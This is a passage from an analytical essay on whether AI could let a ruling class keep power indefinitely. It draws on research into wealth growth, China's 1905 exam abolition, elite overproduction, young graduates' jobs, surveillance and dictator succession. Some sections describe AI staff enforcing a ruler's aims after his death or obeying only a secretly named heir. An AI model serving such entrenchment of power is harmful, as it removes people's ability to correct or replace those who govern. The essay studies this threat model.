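Alexander also considers large families. If a tycoon and all his descendants have four children each, the fifth generation has 1,024 members, each with about a thousandth of the original fortune. Alexander thinks high returns would weaken this effect. They would in absolute terms, since a thousandth of an enormous sum is still a lot of money, but rank depends on each person's share of total wealth. If all fortunes grew at the same rate, however high, each of the 1,024 would still have about a thousandth of the tycoon's share. Division among heirs would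 therefore break up some fortunes but, as Alexander concedes, not all of them, because some owners would leave everything to one child.

Another of Alexander's reasons weakens his own case. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year from the state and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million by the second year, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next payment. Alexander infers that the widest gap might eventually lie between generations, with people born before AI far richer than anyone born later. That would replace a ranking by class with one by date of birth, which nobody can change.

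Taxation is the most promising of the eight, and Alexander considers it "pretty likely". Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs entrepreneurs may stop tolerating them once they are immortal and unemployed. Trammell and Patel agree that a democracy would find redistribution easier to justify under full automation, because taxing people's rewards would no longer discourage hard work. But they also think capital would escape taxes more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, he puts all his new investment in the other. He would have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade if his return were 5% a year, but in less than a year if it were 100%. Only an agreement among many governments would prevent this, and each of them would gain by staying out.

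If governments did manage to cap inequality, Trammell and Patel expect a different kind of turnover. With wealth held roughly equal, the descendants of families with the most children would make up a growing share of society. Under a democratic government, that might in time change who governed.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander later argued that rule by a few rich people was a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and abundance, and that ordinary people would be fine even there. He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case might be owning a moon in one of his galaxies. This may be a good answer to people who worry about being poor, but owning a moon through Amodei's generosity would give them no more say in how the galaxy is run.

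### Turnover among the owners

Alexander's summary of Rudolf has all fortunes growing at the same rate, but Trammell and Patel think they would not, and even small differences would eventually change who was richest. Suppose two families own everything. A has 10% and B has 90%, so B is nine times as rich. Both earn 20% a year, but A reinvests all of it while B spends a tenth. A's wealth then grows by 20% a year and B's by 18%. With continuous growth, the ratio of B's wealth to A's after *t* years is

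9 × e^(−0.02*t*).

The two draw level when this equals 1, which happens after ln 9 / 0.02, or about 110 years. After another 110 years A has 90% and B has 10%. The time depends heavily on the difference in growth:

| A's advantage in growth (percentage points a year) | Years until A draws level with B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 439 |
| 1 | 220 |
| 2 | 110 |
| 5 | 44 |

A and B change places inside a closed class. A was an owner from the start, and its power rests on the same kind of property as B's, although a historian who looked only at the richest family would see a complete reversal in just over two centuries. Similarly, after Venice closed its Great Council, commoners got no nearer to a seat when one noble family overtook another.

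A third family owns nothing, so no growth rate helps it. If it instead had $500,000, it would still struggle to catch up with a family that has a trillion. At a return of 20%, the richer family earns $200 billion a year. It can spend a billion of that and save the other 99.5%, so its fortune grows by 19.9% a year. If the poorer family lives on a state allowance and saves all its returns, its fortune grows by 20% a year. Ignoring anything it saves from the allowance, it needs about 14,500 years to catch up. If it earns only 19.8%, because the best private companies won't take small investors, it falls further behind every year.

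## Ambitious people shut out of office

People who cannot use their ability to earn a fortune or win a post can still try to overthrow those who have both. The third premise of the argument about AI is that they would fail. Elite theory suggests otherwise, since Pareto expected trouble for any ruling class that left capable people stuck at the bottom. On that view, a government that replaced its officials with machines would create its own opposition.

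Governments have rarely closed the main career for educated people all at once, so there are few cases to learn from. China did it in September 1905, and the revolution that ended its last dynasty broke out six years later.

### The end of the Chinese examinations

Under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1911), the main way into China's elite was a series of written examinations on the Confucian classics. Each prefecture held the first level twice every three years, and across the country about two million men competed for some 30,000 places. Those who passed joined the lower gentry. They paid no taxes, the courts could not flog them, and they could earn a living as teachers or as secretaries to officials. A few went on to pass two higher levels and became senior officials.

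Most examination candidates failed. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, failed the first level four times, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus, and led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which some 20 million people died. But Zeng Guofan, who did most to defeat him, came from a farming family and had passed the highest examination in 1838. The system gave the dynasty able defenders as well as enemies, and Broadstreet's *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* suggests that the examinations helped absolute rule last.

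On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished the civil service examinations at every level. The government had planned to phase them out over ten years, but Japan's victory over Russia convinced it that China needed modern schools at once. Study abroad became an advantage in gaining office, but few ordinary families could afford it. Liu Dapeng, a village scholar in the northern province of Shanxi, heard the news within about a week. In December a friend told him that students in the provincial capital were joining new organisations, and he feared that "disasters and calamities" would follow.

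### What the quotas reveal

China had also lost several wars, paid large indemnities and been forced to open its ports, so the revolution of 1911 had many possible causes. Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, isolated the effect of the abolition by comparing prefectures that lost more from it with those that lost less.

The government allowed each prefecture a fixed number of passes. This quota depended more on administrative rank than on population, and was the sum of smaller quotas, mostly of 8, 12, 15 or 20. Quotas hardly ever changed. One set lasted from 1724 to 1851, and another from 1873 until the exams ended in 1905. Similar prefectures could therefore offer very different prospects. If one had 100 passes for a million people and its neighbour had 100 for two million, a young man in the first had twice the chance of joining the gentry, and lost twice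 as much when the exams ended.

If lost prospects made people into revolutionaries, recruitment should have risen most in the prefectures with the most places per head. Bai and Jia found the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined six revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906. Then, for 262 prefectures, they estimated

*R* = *β* × ln(places per head) × *Post* + controls.

*R* is 1 if anyone from the prefecture joined in a given year and 0 otherwise. *Post* is 1 in 1905 and 1906 and 0 before. *β* therefore measures how much more the quota mattered after the abolition than before. The controls remove fixed differences between prefectures, changes that affected the whole country, and trends within each province. They also allow the effects of population, ports, rivers and city size to change in 1905.

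An increase of one standard deviation in places per head, or roughly a doubling, raised the probability that somebody joined in a given year by about 7.7 percentage points, where the average was 16%. In 1911 the same difference was associated with about a five-point higher chance of an early uprising, where the average was 15%. Before 1905, quotas had no visible effect on recruitment.

The evidence from timing is limited because the largest organisation, the Revolutionary Alliance, was new. Its first members joined in July 1905, and it officially began in August. Bai and Jia checked its records month by month and found that quotas started to matter only after the abolition on 2 September, but they had just two months of earlier recruitment for comparison.

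### Other explanations for the revolution

High-quota prefectures might simply have been more rebellious. To test this, Bai and Jia looked at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, and found no connection between it and quotas. This is some evidence against that explanation, but most Boxers were landless peasants, so the test is a poor measure of how rebellious the local scholars were.

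Quotas may also have reflected something else, such as political connections. Bai and Jia therefore used two sources of variation in quotas that should have had no direct effect on revolution. One was the number of small rivers for a given total length of river. Counties tended to form around rivers, and each county brought its prefecture more places. The other was a short-term change in examination success before 1425, just before the government first introduced quotas. Using both, they got an estimate about twice as large as the original.

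They also considered who might have turned against the dynasty. If the abolition had signalled that the state was weakening, tax revenue should have fallen more where quotas were high, but it didn't. If existing degree-holders had rebelled because they could no longer rise, a prefecture's record of producing senior officials should have explained the pattern, but only the entry-level quota did. Students who had been to Japan did contribute to the revolution, but their influence was much the same before and after 1905. The remaining explanation was that commoners who had expected to compete lost hope, and Bai and Jia (2016) kept that interpretation in the published version.

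*The Making of Bad Gentry*, a later article on the same reform, instead links the end of the examinations to worse local government and protests against local elites. Gentry who could no longer win promotion had less reason to behave well, so some of the anger in high-quota prefectures may have come from the people they governed. That might help explain the uprisings of 1911, but it is a less natural explanation for why people joined secret revolutionary societies in 1905.

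The membership lists record where people came from but not whether they had sat an examination. However, Bai and Jia found biographies of 63 leaders of the Revolutionary Alliance. Of the 32 with only a traditional education, 12 had joined a revolutionary group before 1905 and 20 joined afterwards. Of the 31 with some modern schooling, 17 had joined before 1905 and 14 joined afterwards. As expected, a larger share of the traditionally educated leaders joined after 1905, but the sample is small.

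The frustrated scholars also did not bring down the dynasty alone. The revolution began on 10 October 1911, when soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, in Hubei province. Some educated men had joined the army after their old career closed. One veteran recalled that 36 of the 96 men who enlisted with him in Hubei in 1905 held examination degrees. Yuan Shikai, who controlled the best troops in the north, then negotiated the emperor's abdication and became president himself. If machines had staffed the army, the scholars could not have joined it, and there would have been no soldiers to mutiny.

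### Turchin's theory of elite overproduction

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who studied animal populations before he turned to history, thinks China's experience was typical. He argues that societies become unstable when far more people want elite positions than there are positions, a condition he calls elite overproduction. If the number of candidates for ten posts rises from 11 to 20, the number disappointed rises from one to ten. AI could have the same effect by removing posts. If only five posts were left for the original 11 candidates, six would be disappointed.

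Some of the disappointed become a counter-elite, but in Turchin's theory they also need ordinary people's living standards to be falling, which brings them followers, and the state to be short of money and trust. In *Ages of Discord* (2016), he measures elite discontent, popular hardship and state weakness, then multiplies the three. The total rises eightfold if each doubles, but it stays close to zero if either hardship or state weakness does, even when many graduates are angry.

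In an essay on AI written after the release of ChatGPT, Turchin notes that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. This caused hardly any political disturbance, because horses have no social power. Workers without degrees have some, but he thinks they need leaders from the elite to turn their discontent into a revolution. In his view, AI would be more dangerous than earlier machines because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise.

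Turchin worries most about lawyers, and points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all in that profession. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and about 4 by 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates' reported starting salaries are around $190,000, about half are around $60,000, and almost none are in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and he expects this to produce a mass of ambitious young people with "nothing to lose but their crushing student loans".

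Lincoln and Gandhi, whom he also mentions, were lawyers too, as were many politicians who never led a revolt. Lawyers are common among all kinds of leaders, so a list of revolutionary ones doesn't show that a surplus of lawyers causes revolutions. The American surplus also stopped growing some time ago. The American Bar Association counted about 1.3 million lawyers in 2024, which is still roughly 4 per 1,000 people. AI may yet ruin the profession, but about 93% of that year's law graduates found jobs within ten months, a record.

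### Doubts about Turchin's method

Turchin's best evidence is a forecast he made in a short note in *Nature* in 2010. He warned that stagnant wages, growing inequality, surplus graduates and public debt pointed to instability in the United States. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. Stewart Rhodes, whose Oath Keepers militia took part, closely fits Turchin's theory because he was a Yale law graduate who had lost his licence to practise. But this is only one forecast about one country, and the attack did not change who governed.

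The sociologist Jack Goldstone thinks the theory explains dozens of past revolutions better than any alternative. He devised the original model in the 1980s, as he says in *A review essay on End Times* (2023), so he is not a neutral judge. He reports Turchin's finding that the pattern led to revolution, civil war or some other violent breakdown in 75% of past cases. But the database behind that figure consists of societies that had already entered a crisis, so it can't show how often a society has a surplus of aspirants and stays calm. In South Korea, for instance, around 70% of young adults have been through higher education, and governments still change hands by election. Turchin could answer that the other two pressures were low there. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures all three pressures in advance.

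Elite overproduction is also hard to measure. Nobody keeps a register of people who want to join the elite, so Turchin relies on substitutes such as the number of lawyers and the cost of attending Yale compared with a worker's wage. A researcher who can choose among many measures may pick the ones that fit the theory. Scott Alexander was suspicious of both the data and the theory when he reviewed *Ages of Discord*. Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that those suspicions were misplaced, though he admitted that the book was highly technical. A hostile review in Compact of his later book, *End Times*, accepts that elite overproduction could offer important insights but complains that the book's concepts are vague. It is unclear, for example, whether an unemployed lawyer, a rich man who wants a Senate seat and a graduate working in a café all belong to the same surplus.

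Few historians have checked Turchin's cases in detail. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026) used citations to show that academic historians mostly ignore work of this kind, which he attributes to differences in method. When the historian Bret Devereaux dismissed elite overproduction in passing, Turchin replied in *On Testing Theories in History* that it had "fared quite well in empirical tests". Bai and Jia's study supports the general idea more strongly than anything in Turchin's own index, because it compares places that lost different amounts of opportunity.

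### Young graduates since 2022

If AI has begun to close careers to educated people, the first signs should appear in entry-level jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

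Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment grew by about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halves to 9 points when they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. These results are hard to interpret because graduate jobs may have suffered for some other reason, or AI may be affecting them because they are the jobs it can do.

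Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring. They argue that beginners are harder to supervise and teach when everyone is at home, so employers prefer people who already know the job. The occupations best suited to remote work also tend to be the most exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one may pick up the effect of the other. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often to nothing.

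Brynjolfsson and colleagues then added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, and the 18-point difference fell only to 15 points. The two studies measure different things, since one counts young people in jobs and the other measures the share of hires who are junior. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so either factor could have grown or faded since.

Other research is divided. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have also found that hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs suffered in the United States and Britain from 2022. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. OPB's *Many recent grads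 say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found unemployment among younger graduates rose as remote jobs increased after the pandemic, and that AI did not explain the rise. In the same report, the economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs.

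Starting a career in office work has probably become harder, and AI may be part of the reason, though total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the payroll data fell by only about 2%. None of this research measures political behaviour, and most of the jobs it covers, such as customer service, were never a route into the ruling class.

The way the jobs are disappearing may also make revolt less likely. In 1905 every candidate in China learned within days that the government had ended his career. An American graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether AI, remote work or a stronger candidate was responsible, and has no single decree to oppose. Researchers could use a version of Bai and Jia's method to test whether such people turn to radical politics. They would check whether membership of militant groups, or arrests for political violence, later rose more in districts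 that lost more entry-level jobs.

### Keeping the excluded quiet

Bai and Jia include a simple model of the decision to revolt, which is also useful for thinking about AI. In a slightly simplified form, a person joins if

*S* × (chance of rising after a revolution − chance of rising now) × (elite income − ordinary income) > cost of joining.

*S* stands for the strength of the movement, which depends on how many other people join and how easily they can coordinate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elite position is worth 100 more than an ordinary one, that a revolution would give a person a 30% chance of getting an elite position, and that *S* is 0.5.

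| Situation | Expected gain from joining | Cost | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers open, with a 10% chance of rising | 10 | 12 | No |
| Careers closed | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Careers closed, income support halves the gap | 7.5 | 12 | No |
| Careers closed, policing doubles the cost | 15 | 24 | No |
| The same, but AI tools double the movement's strength | 30 | 24 | Yes |

Income support could placate ambitious outsiders only if it narrowed the gap between them and insiders, and an equal payment to everyone would leave that gap unchanged. In Turchin's index, support would instead reduce hardship among ordinary people, leaving a counter-elite with fewer followers. But revolutionaries often want influence more than money. Robespierre had a respectable legal practice in 1789, and Lenin's mother helped to support him for years, which gave him more time to write and organise.

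Rulers could also offer status without power. At Versailles, Louis XIV's nobles competed for privileges such as holding the candlestick while he undressed, and no great noble led a serious revolt against the monarchy after the civil wars of 1648–53. In a comment under his essay, Turchin suggests state-created jobs, among other remedies. Egypt tried this in the early 1960s, when it began guaranteeing every university graduate a government job. The promise encouraged more people to get degrees, and by the 1990s graduates were waiting ten years or more for a job. In 2011 many young graduates joined the protests that brought down Hosni Mubarak. A government made rich by AI could afford far more posts than Egypt could, but a job that a machine does better may not earn people much respect.

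Policing makes it riskier to join an opposition movement. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. They collected more reports than they could use, and that October security forces in Leipzig stood aside while 70,000 people marched. AI could read every report and might also replace the forces that stood aside. Some evidence suggests that automated surveillance already helps rulers. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But they studied local protests, which are much smaller than a movement able to threaten the national government.

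### AI in the hands of challengers

People shut out of office would have AI too. Michels thought that a large movement depends on full-time officials to run its newspapers, accounts and negotiations. A new party could give much of that work to AI before it had the money to pay anyone. AI could also plan campaigns, find sympathisers and write a different message to each of them. Bai and Jia found that the effect of lost careers on revolution was weaker in prefectures where people spoke several dialects, probably because they found it harder to organise together. AI translation would remove much of that obstacle.

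If AI can do the work of organisers, popular movements may also need fewer leaders from the elite. A revolt could then start among people whom Turchin considers too badly organised to lead one. Frustrated lawyers would matter less, although they might still be better than AI at winning people's trust and persuading them to take risks.

The same tools would help a government infiltrate its opponents. Yevno Azef ran the terrorist wing of Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries while he was a paid police informer, but in 1904 he also helped organise the murder of the interior minister, who was in charge of the police. A government with AI could create thousands of fake members for much less than it cost to pay Azef. Once people suspected this, they might stop trusting anyone they had not met in person, and a movement that had grown quickly online would have to start again with small groups of friends.

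Challengers would also depend on someone else for their AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to help them, or report them. A model they have downloaded is harder to take away, but the government would probably have better models and far more computing power. That advantage matters more in a contest between automated forces than in writing leaflets.

In August 2020 hundreds of thousands of people in Belarus protested against a rigged election. They coordinated through messaging apps, and many of them worked in the country's large software industry. Hackers later copied police databases and disrupted the railways. But the president, Alexander Lukashenko, kept power because his police, soldiers and officials stayed loyal. Goldstone recounts Turchin's comparison with Ukraine, where the president fled in 2014 after the military and administrative elites split and important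 oligarchs and members of parliament joined the opposition. Better tools would have made it easier for the Belarusian protesters to fill the squares in Minsk, but they had already managed to do that. They lacked people inside the state who would change sides.

An AI-staffed state would have very few such people, so the third premise depends heavily on the first. If no one can desert the rulers, as soldiers did when they refused to fire, challengers have to defeat the state's machines or take control of them. Unemployed software engineers might know how to take control of them, especially if they had worked on the systems before losing their jobs. That opportunity is much more limited than the one in 1911, when former examination candidates could enlist in the army they hoped to turn against the emperor.

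### During the transition and after it

Turchin expects AI to be destabilising for perhaps a decade, until people learn to work with it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could make institutions last for millions of years, but they are describing a world in which machines can already do everything. Both predictions could therefore be right, since blocked careers could cause revolt in the earlier period and revolt could become impossible in the later one.

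Rulers would have the most to fear during the transition. Machines would have taken many of the jobs that educated people had trained for, but human soldiers, engineers and officials would still do enough of the work to bring down a government by refusing to do it. Some of those officials would expect to be replaced next, which would give them a reason to side with people who had already lost their careers.

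The danger in this period would depend on the order in which jobs disappeared. A ruler who automated his police and army first could close other careers afterwards at little risk. If he automated offices first, he would create opponents while he still needed human guards. By late 2026 AI had made far more progress in offices than in armies, none of which had publicly replaced its officers with AI. That order is riskier for rulers, but only if AI eventually removes many more careers than it had by then. A cautious government might keep hiring young officials it didn't need until its forces were fully automated.

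There might also be fewer frustrated aspirants after the transition. The men who lost their careers when China abolished its civil service exams in 1905 had spent years memorising the classics, expecting a reward. Children who grew up in an AI-staffed society would never have expected to become officials, and might not feel that anyone had taken anything from them. Some would still want power, even without having trained for office. But they would resemble Turchin's horses more than his lawyers, because they would no longer have any work to withhold.

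A revolt during the transition could still bring a new group to power, and that group would inherit whatever AI staff the old rulers had built. It might dismantle the system or require it to hold elections, but it might also complete the system and use it to keep everyone else out. The Bolsheviks spent years hiding from the tsar's secret police, then founded their own in December 1917, within weeks of taking power.

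## Death, succession and the remaining ways to lose power

Lenin, who set up that police force, had a stroke in May 1922. The following winter he dictated notes on his possible successors, found fault with all of them, and recommended removing Joseph Stalin as the party's general secretary. After Lenin died in January 1924, the other leaders kept the notes unpublished and left Stalin in his post. By the end of 1929 Stalin had defeated every rival.

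The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that a ruler's death would no longer give anyone such an opening, because his AI staff would keep pursuing his aims or serve his chosen heir.

### The heir as a rival

If a ruler names an heir, the heir gains from the ruler's early death and can gather a following in the meantime. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters can't expect a reward for their loyalty after he dies, so they prepare for a fight. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call these the crown-prince problem and the coordination problem.

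Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan lost power to his own successor. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept control as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022 Tokayev took advantage of mass protests to force him out of that post and arrested his allies. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes two cases in which a ruler's plans for his family turned his own side against him. Hosni Mubarak angered Egypt's elite before the 2011 revolution by planning to hand power to his son, and the Zimbabwean army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

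Succession can cause trouble long before the ruler is ill. Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, wrote that the day of succession "casts a long shadow before". Mao Zedong turned on Liu Shaoqi, his expected successor, who died in custody in 1969. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian says that Liu's difficulty was having to guess what Mao wanted when Mao was suspicious and kept changing his mind, rather than having a rival set of policies.

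### Why eldest sons made kings safer

In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, solves both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait for his father to die.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They sorted the states by law of succession. Besides primogeniture, the main systems were election, in which nobles usually chose from the royal family, and seniority, in which the throne passed to the ruler's next brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if people in his own country murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

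| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Primogeniture spread over time, so these differences might exist only because thrones in general became safer. Kokkonen and Sundell used a Cox model, which compares the risk of deposition among monarchs who had reigned equally long. After they allowed for trends over time, the risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was 63% lower when they also allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, and about two-thirds lower when they compared each state only with itself. That last estimate rests on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. Kings may still have introduced primogeniture when they were already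 strong, which would make it look more effective than it was.

The evidence that the heir's patience explains the difference is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. But rebels who overthrow a king have good reason not to crown his son, so the deposition may explain the choice of successor rather than the other way round.

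A later study avoids part of this difficulty by using natural deaths, because their timing usually doesn't depend on whether conditions favor rebels. It covers 28 states over 800 years. Its main result, as quoted by Opalo (2020) in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, is that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, but hereditary succession reduced that risk.

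Primogeniture also produced untested rulers. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states that used it than in other states. After 200 to 300 years this reversed, perhaps because internal peace had made the primogeniture states stronger. Of the 19 states that practised primogeniture throughout, ten survived to the end of the period, and only one of the other nine, Mallorca, was conquered. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them to invaders.

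Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* that relatives also protected a monarch from other powerful families, although male relatives did less to protect him from his own family. A ruler whose army ran on AI would not need cousins as commanders, and a small family would contain fewer people who could claim the throne.

### When the ruler dies and his group stays

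About a third of these monarchs were deposed, nearly always by other members of the elite, so the king's safety is not quite the same as the ruling class's. Modern data separate the two better. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* describes research by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor on all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The same group still held power under the same rules a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

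Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that a dead ruler leaves behind people who supported him to the end and who would risk their own privileges by fighting one another. When Islam Karimov died in 2016, Uzbekistan's elite gave the interim presidency to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without any upheaval, although the constitution assigned it to the chairman of the Senate.

Comparing deaths in office with coups and revolts makes death look less disruptive than it is, because a ruler who dies in office has usually outlasted his opponents, whereas coups and revolts happen to regimes already in trouble. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, used a fairer test by comparing successful and failed assassination attempts, since luck often decides which succeed. Successful attempts against autocrats led on average to lasting moves towards democracy, relative to failed ones. Sudden deaths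 open up regimes more than deaths after a long illness, perhaps because the surviving elite has no time to prepare.

Personal dictatorships are also more likely to collapse when the leader dies. This happened to 22% of regimes without a strong party or army, against 6% of the rest. Guinea had a ruling party and regular elections, but both depended on the president, Ahmed Sékou Touré. He died during heart surgery in March 1984, and within about a week soldiers had seized power and dissolved the party. A dictator who replaced his party and his officers with AI would be running a very personal regime, so the AI would have to keep it in power after his death, as a strong party does now.

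### Caplan against Sandberg

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession has limited the worst governments in history. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether a totalitarian state could last indefinitely. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, he holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and Deng Xiaoping began to free the Chinese economy after Mao died in 1976.

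Caplan argues that a regime also has trouble raising believers to take over. If it cuts future leaders off from the rest of the world, it falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn about other countries, they see people living better there. He concludes in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that "succession is the key to longevity", and that any technology that solved the succession problem would be a great danger. He has estimated an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

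That figure comes from Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, in which Sandberg disagrees with it. He had fitted a Cox model to a database of political leaders to see how much age raised their risk of losing power, then removed ageing from the model. Authoritarian rulers lasted about 12 years on average, and removing ageing added only four years. Their risk is high at first, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later climbs slowly, partly because they grow old. But most lose power to the people around them before age matters.

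In 2023, *AGI and Lock-in* still described Sandberg's results as forthcoming, and he does not appear to have published them since. Without the data and the model, other researchers can't check the four-year figure, so it deserves less weight than Kokkonen and Sundell's results.

Even if the figure is right, it fits Caplan's view better than it seems to, because ageing matters most to rulers who have already defeated their rivals. Sandberg's average includes many rulers who last a year or two, while Caplan is thinking of men like Stalin and Mao, who stayed for decades. Among autocrats since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that death was the most common exit, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups only 10%.

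An average can also hide a few extreme cases. In the discussion under *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter worries about the perhaps 2% of dictators who might keep control of their country for over 1,000 years. If one dictator in 250 ruled for an extra 1,000 years and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by four years. Records of past leaders can't show whether such a long rule is possible, because all of those leaders aged.

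Caplan's claim about ideology needs a different test. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) accepts that reformers followed both Stalin and Mao. But Khrushchev and Deng were veterans of the parties they came to lead, so policy changed far more than the ruling class did. The Soviet party eventually lost power because of a later succession. Three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the Politburo then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan describes him as a cautious opportunist who saw the danger of his reforms too late. In Caplan's account, Gorbachev was too squeamish for the mass killing that by then was the only way to save his position.

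### Ageless rulers and secret heirs

AI might speed up medical research enough to stop people ageing. A ruler who did not age would still need an heir in case he died in an accident, but Tullock's solution would no longer work, because it relies on a young prince being willing to wait for his inheritance. If his father might live for centuries, the prince's best chance of the throne is a plot. Obedient AI troops could stop the plot, so the fourth premise depends on the first.

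Longer lives might also make dictators better at governing. *No Country for Old Men* presents a model in which a dictator with less time left does less for economic growth, and supports it with data on dictators from 116 countries. A dictator who didn't age might invest more and give his subjects less reason to revolt.

Rulers who do die could use AI to name an heir in secret. In 1723 the Yongzheng emperor of China sealed the name of his chosen son in a box behind a plaque in the palace, so that nobody could flatter or murder the heir without knowing who he was. When Yongzheng died in 1735, the Qianlong emperor succeeded him without a struggle. The method relied on officials to open the box and accept the choice. AI staff could keep the secret and then obey only the person named.

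They could not supply a decision that the ruler had failed to make. In 1722 Peter the Great gave Russian rulers the right to name any heir, but he died in 1725 without naming one. Kokkonen and Sundell note that European monarchs with the same power often put off using it or changed their minds.

### Executors and stored minds

A ruler may care more about his policies than about his heir, but human executors can ignore his wishes. Louis XIV left a will that limited the powers of his nephew, the duke of Orléans, who was to govern France on behalf of a five-year-old king. On 2 September 1715, the day after Louis died, the judges of the Parlement of Paris set those limits aside. In return, Orléans restored the judges' right to object to royal laws before registering them, a bargain that AI executors loyal to the dead king would have refused.

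*AGI and Lock-in* explains how such executors might stay faithful for centuries. Whenever a new kind of problem came up, the institution would start a copy of an AI in its original state and tell it only what it needed to judge the case. That copy would have had no experiences that could have changed its values. To keep the framing of the facts from affecting the answer, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them debate. It could remove random errors by majority vote.

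The founder's mind might also survive in some form, either as a computer emulation of his brain or in an AI that had questioned him at length about hard cases. His successors would then have much less freedom to interpret his views than successors have had in the past. Stalin cited Lenin when he forced peasants onto collective farms, as did Gorbachev when he legalised private cooperatives, and such an emulation or AI could have contradicted either of them.

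But he would have known only what somebody told him about the intervening years. A faction that controlled the briefings could get the answers it wanted from him, much as the Tang eunuchs gained power by carrying the emperor's documents. Briefing each copy differently would help only if no faction controlled all the briefings.

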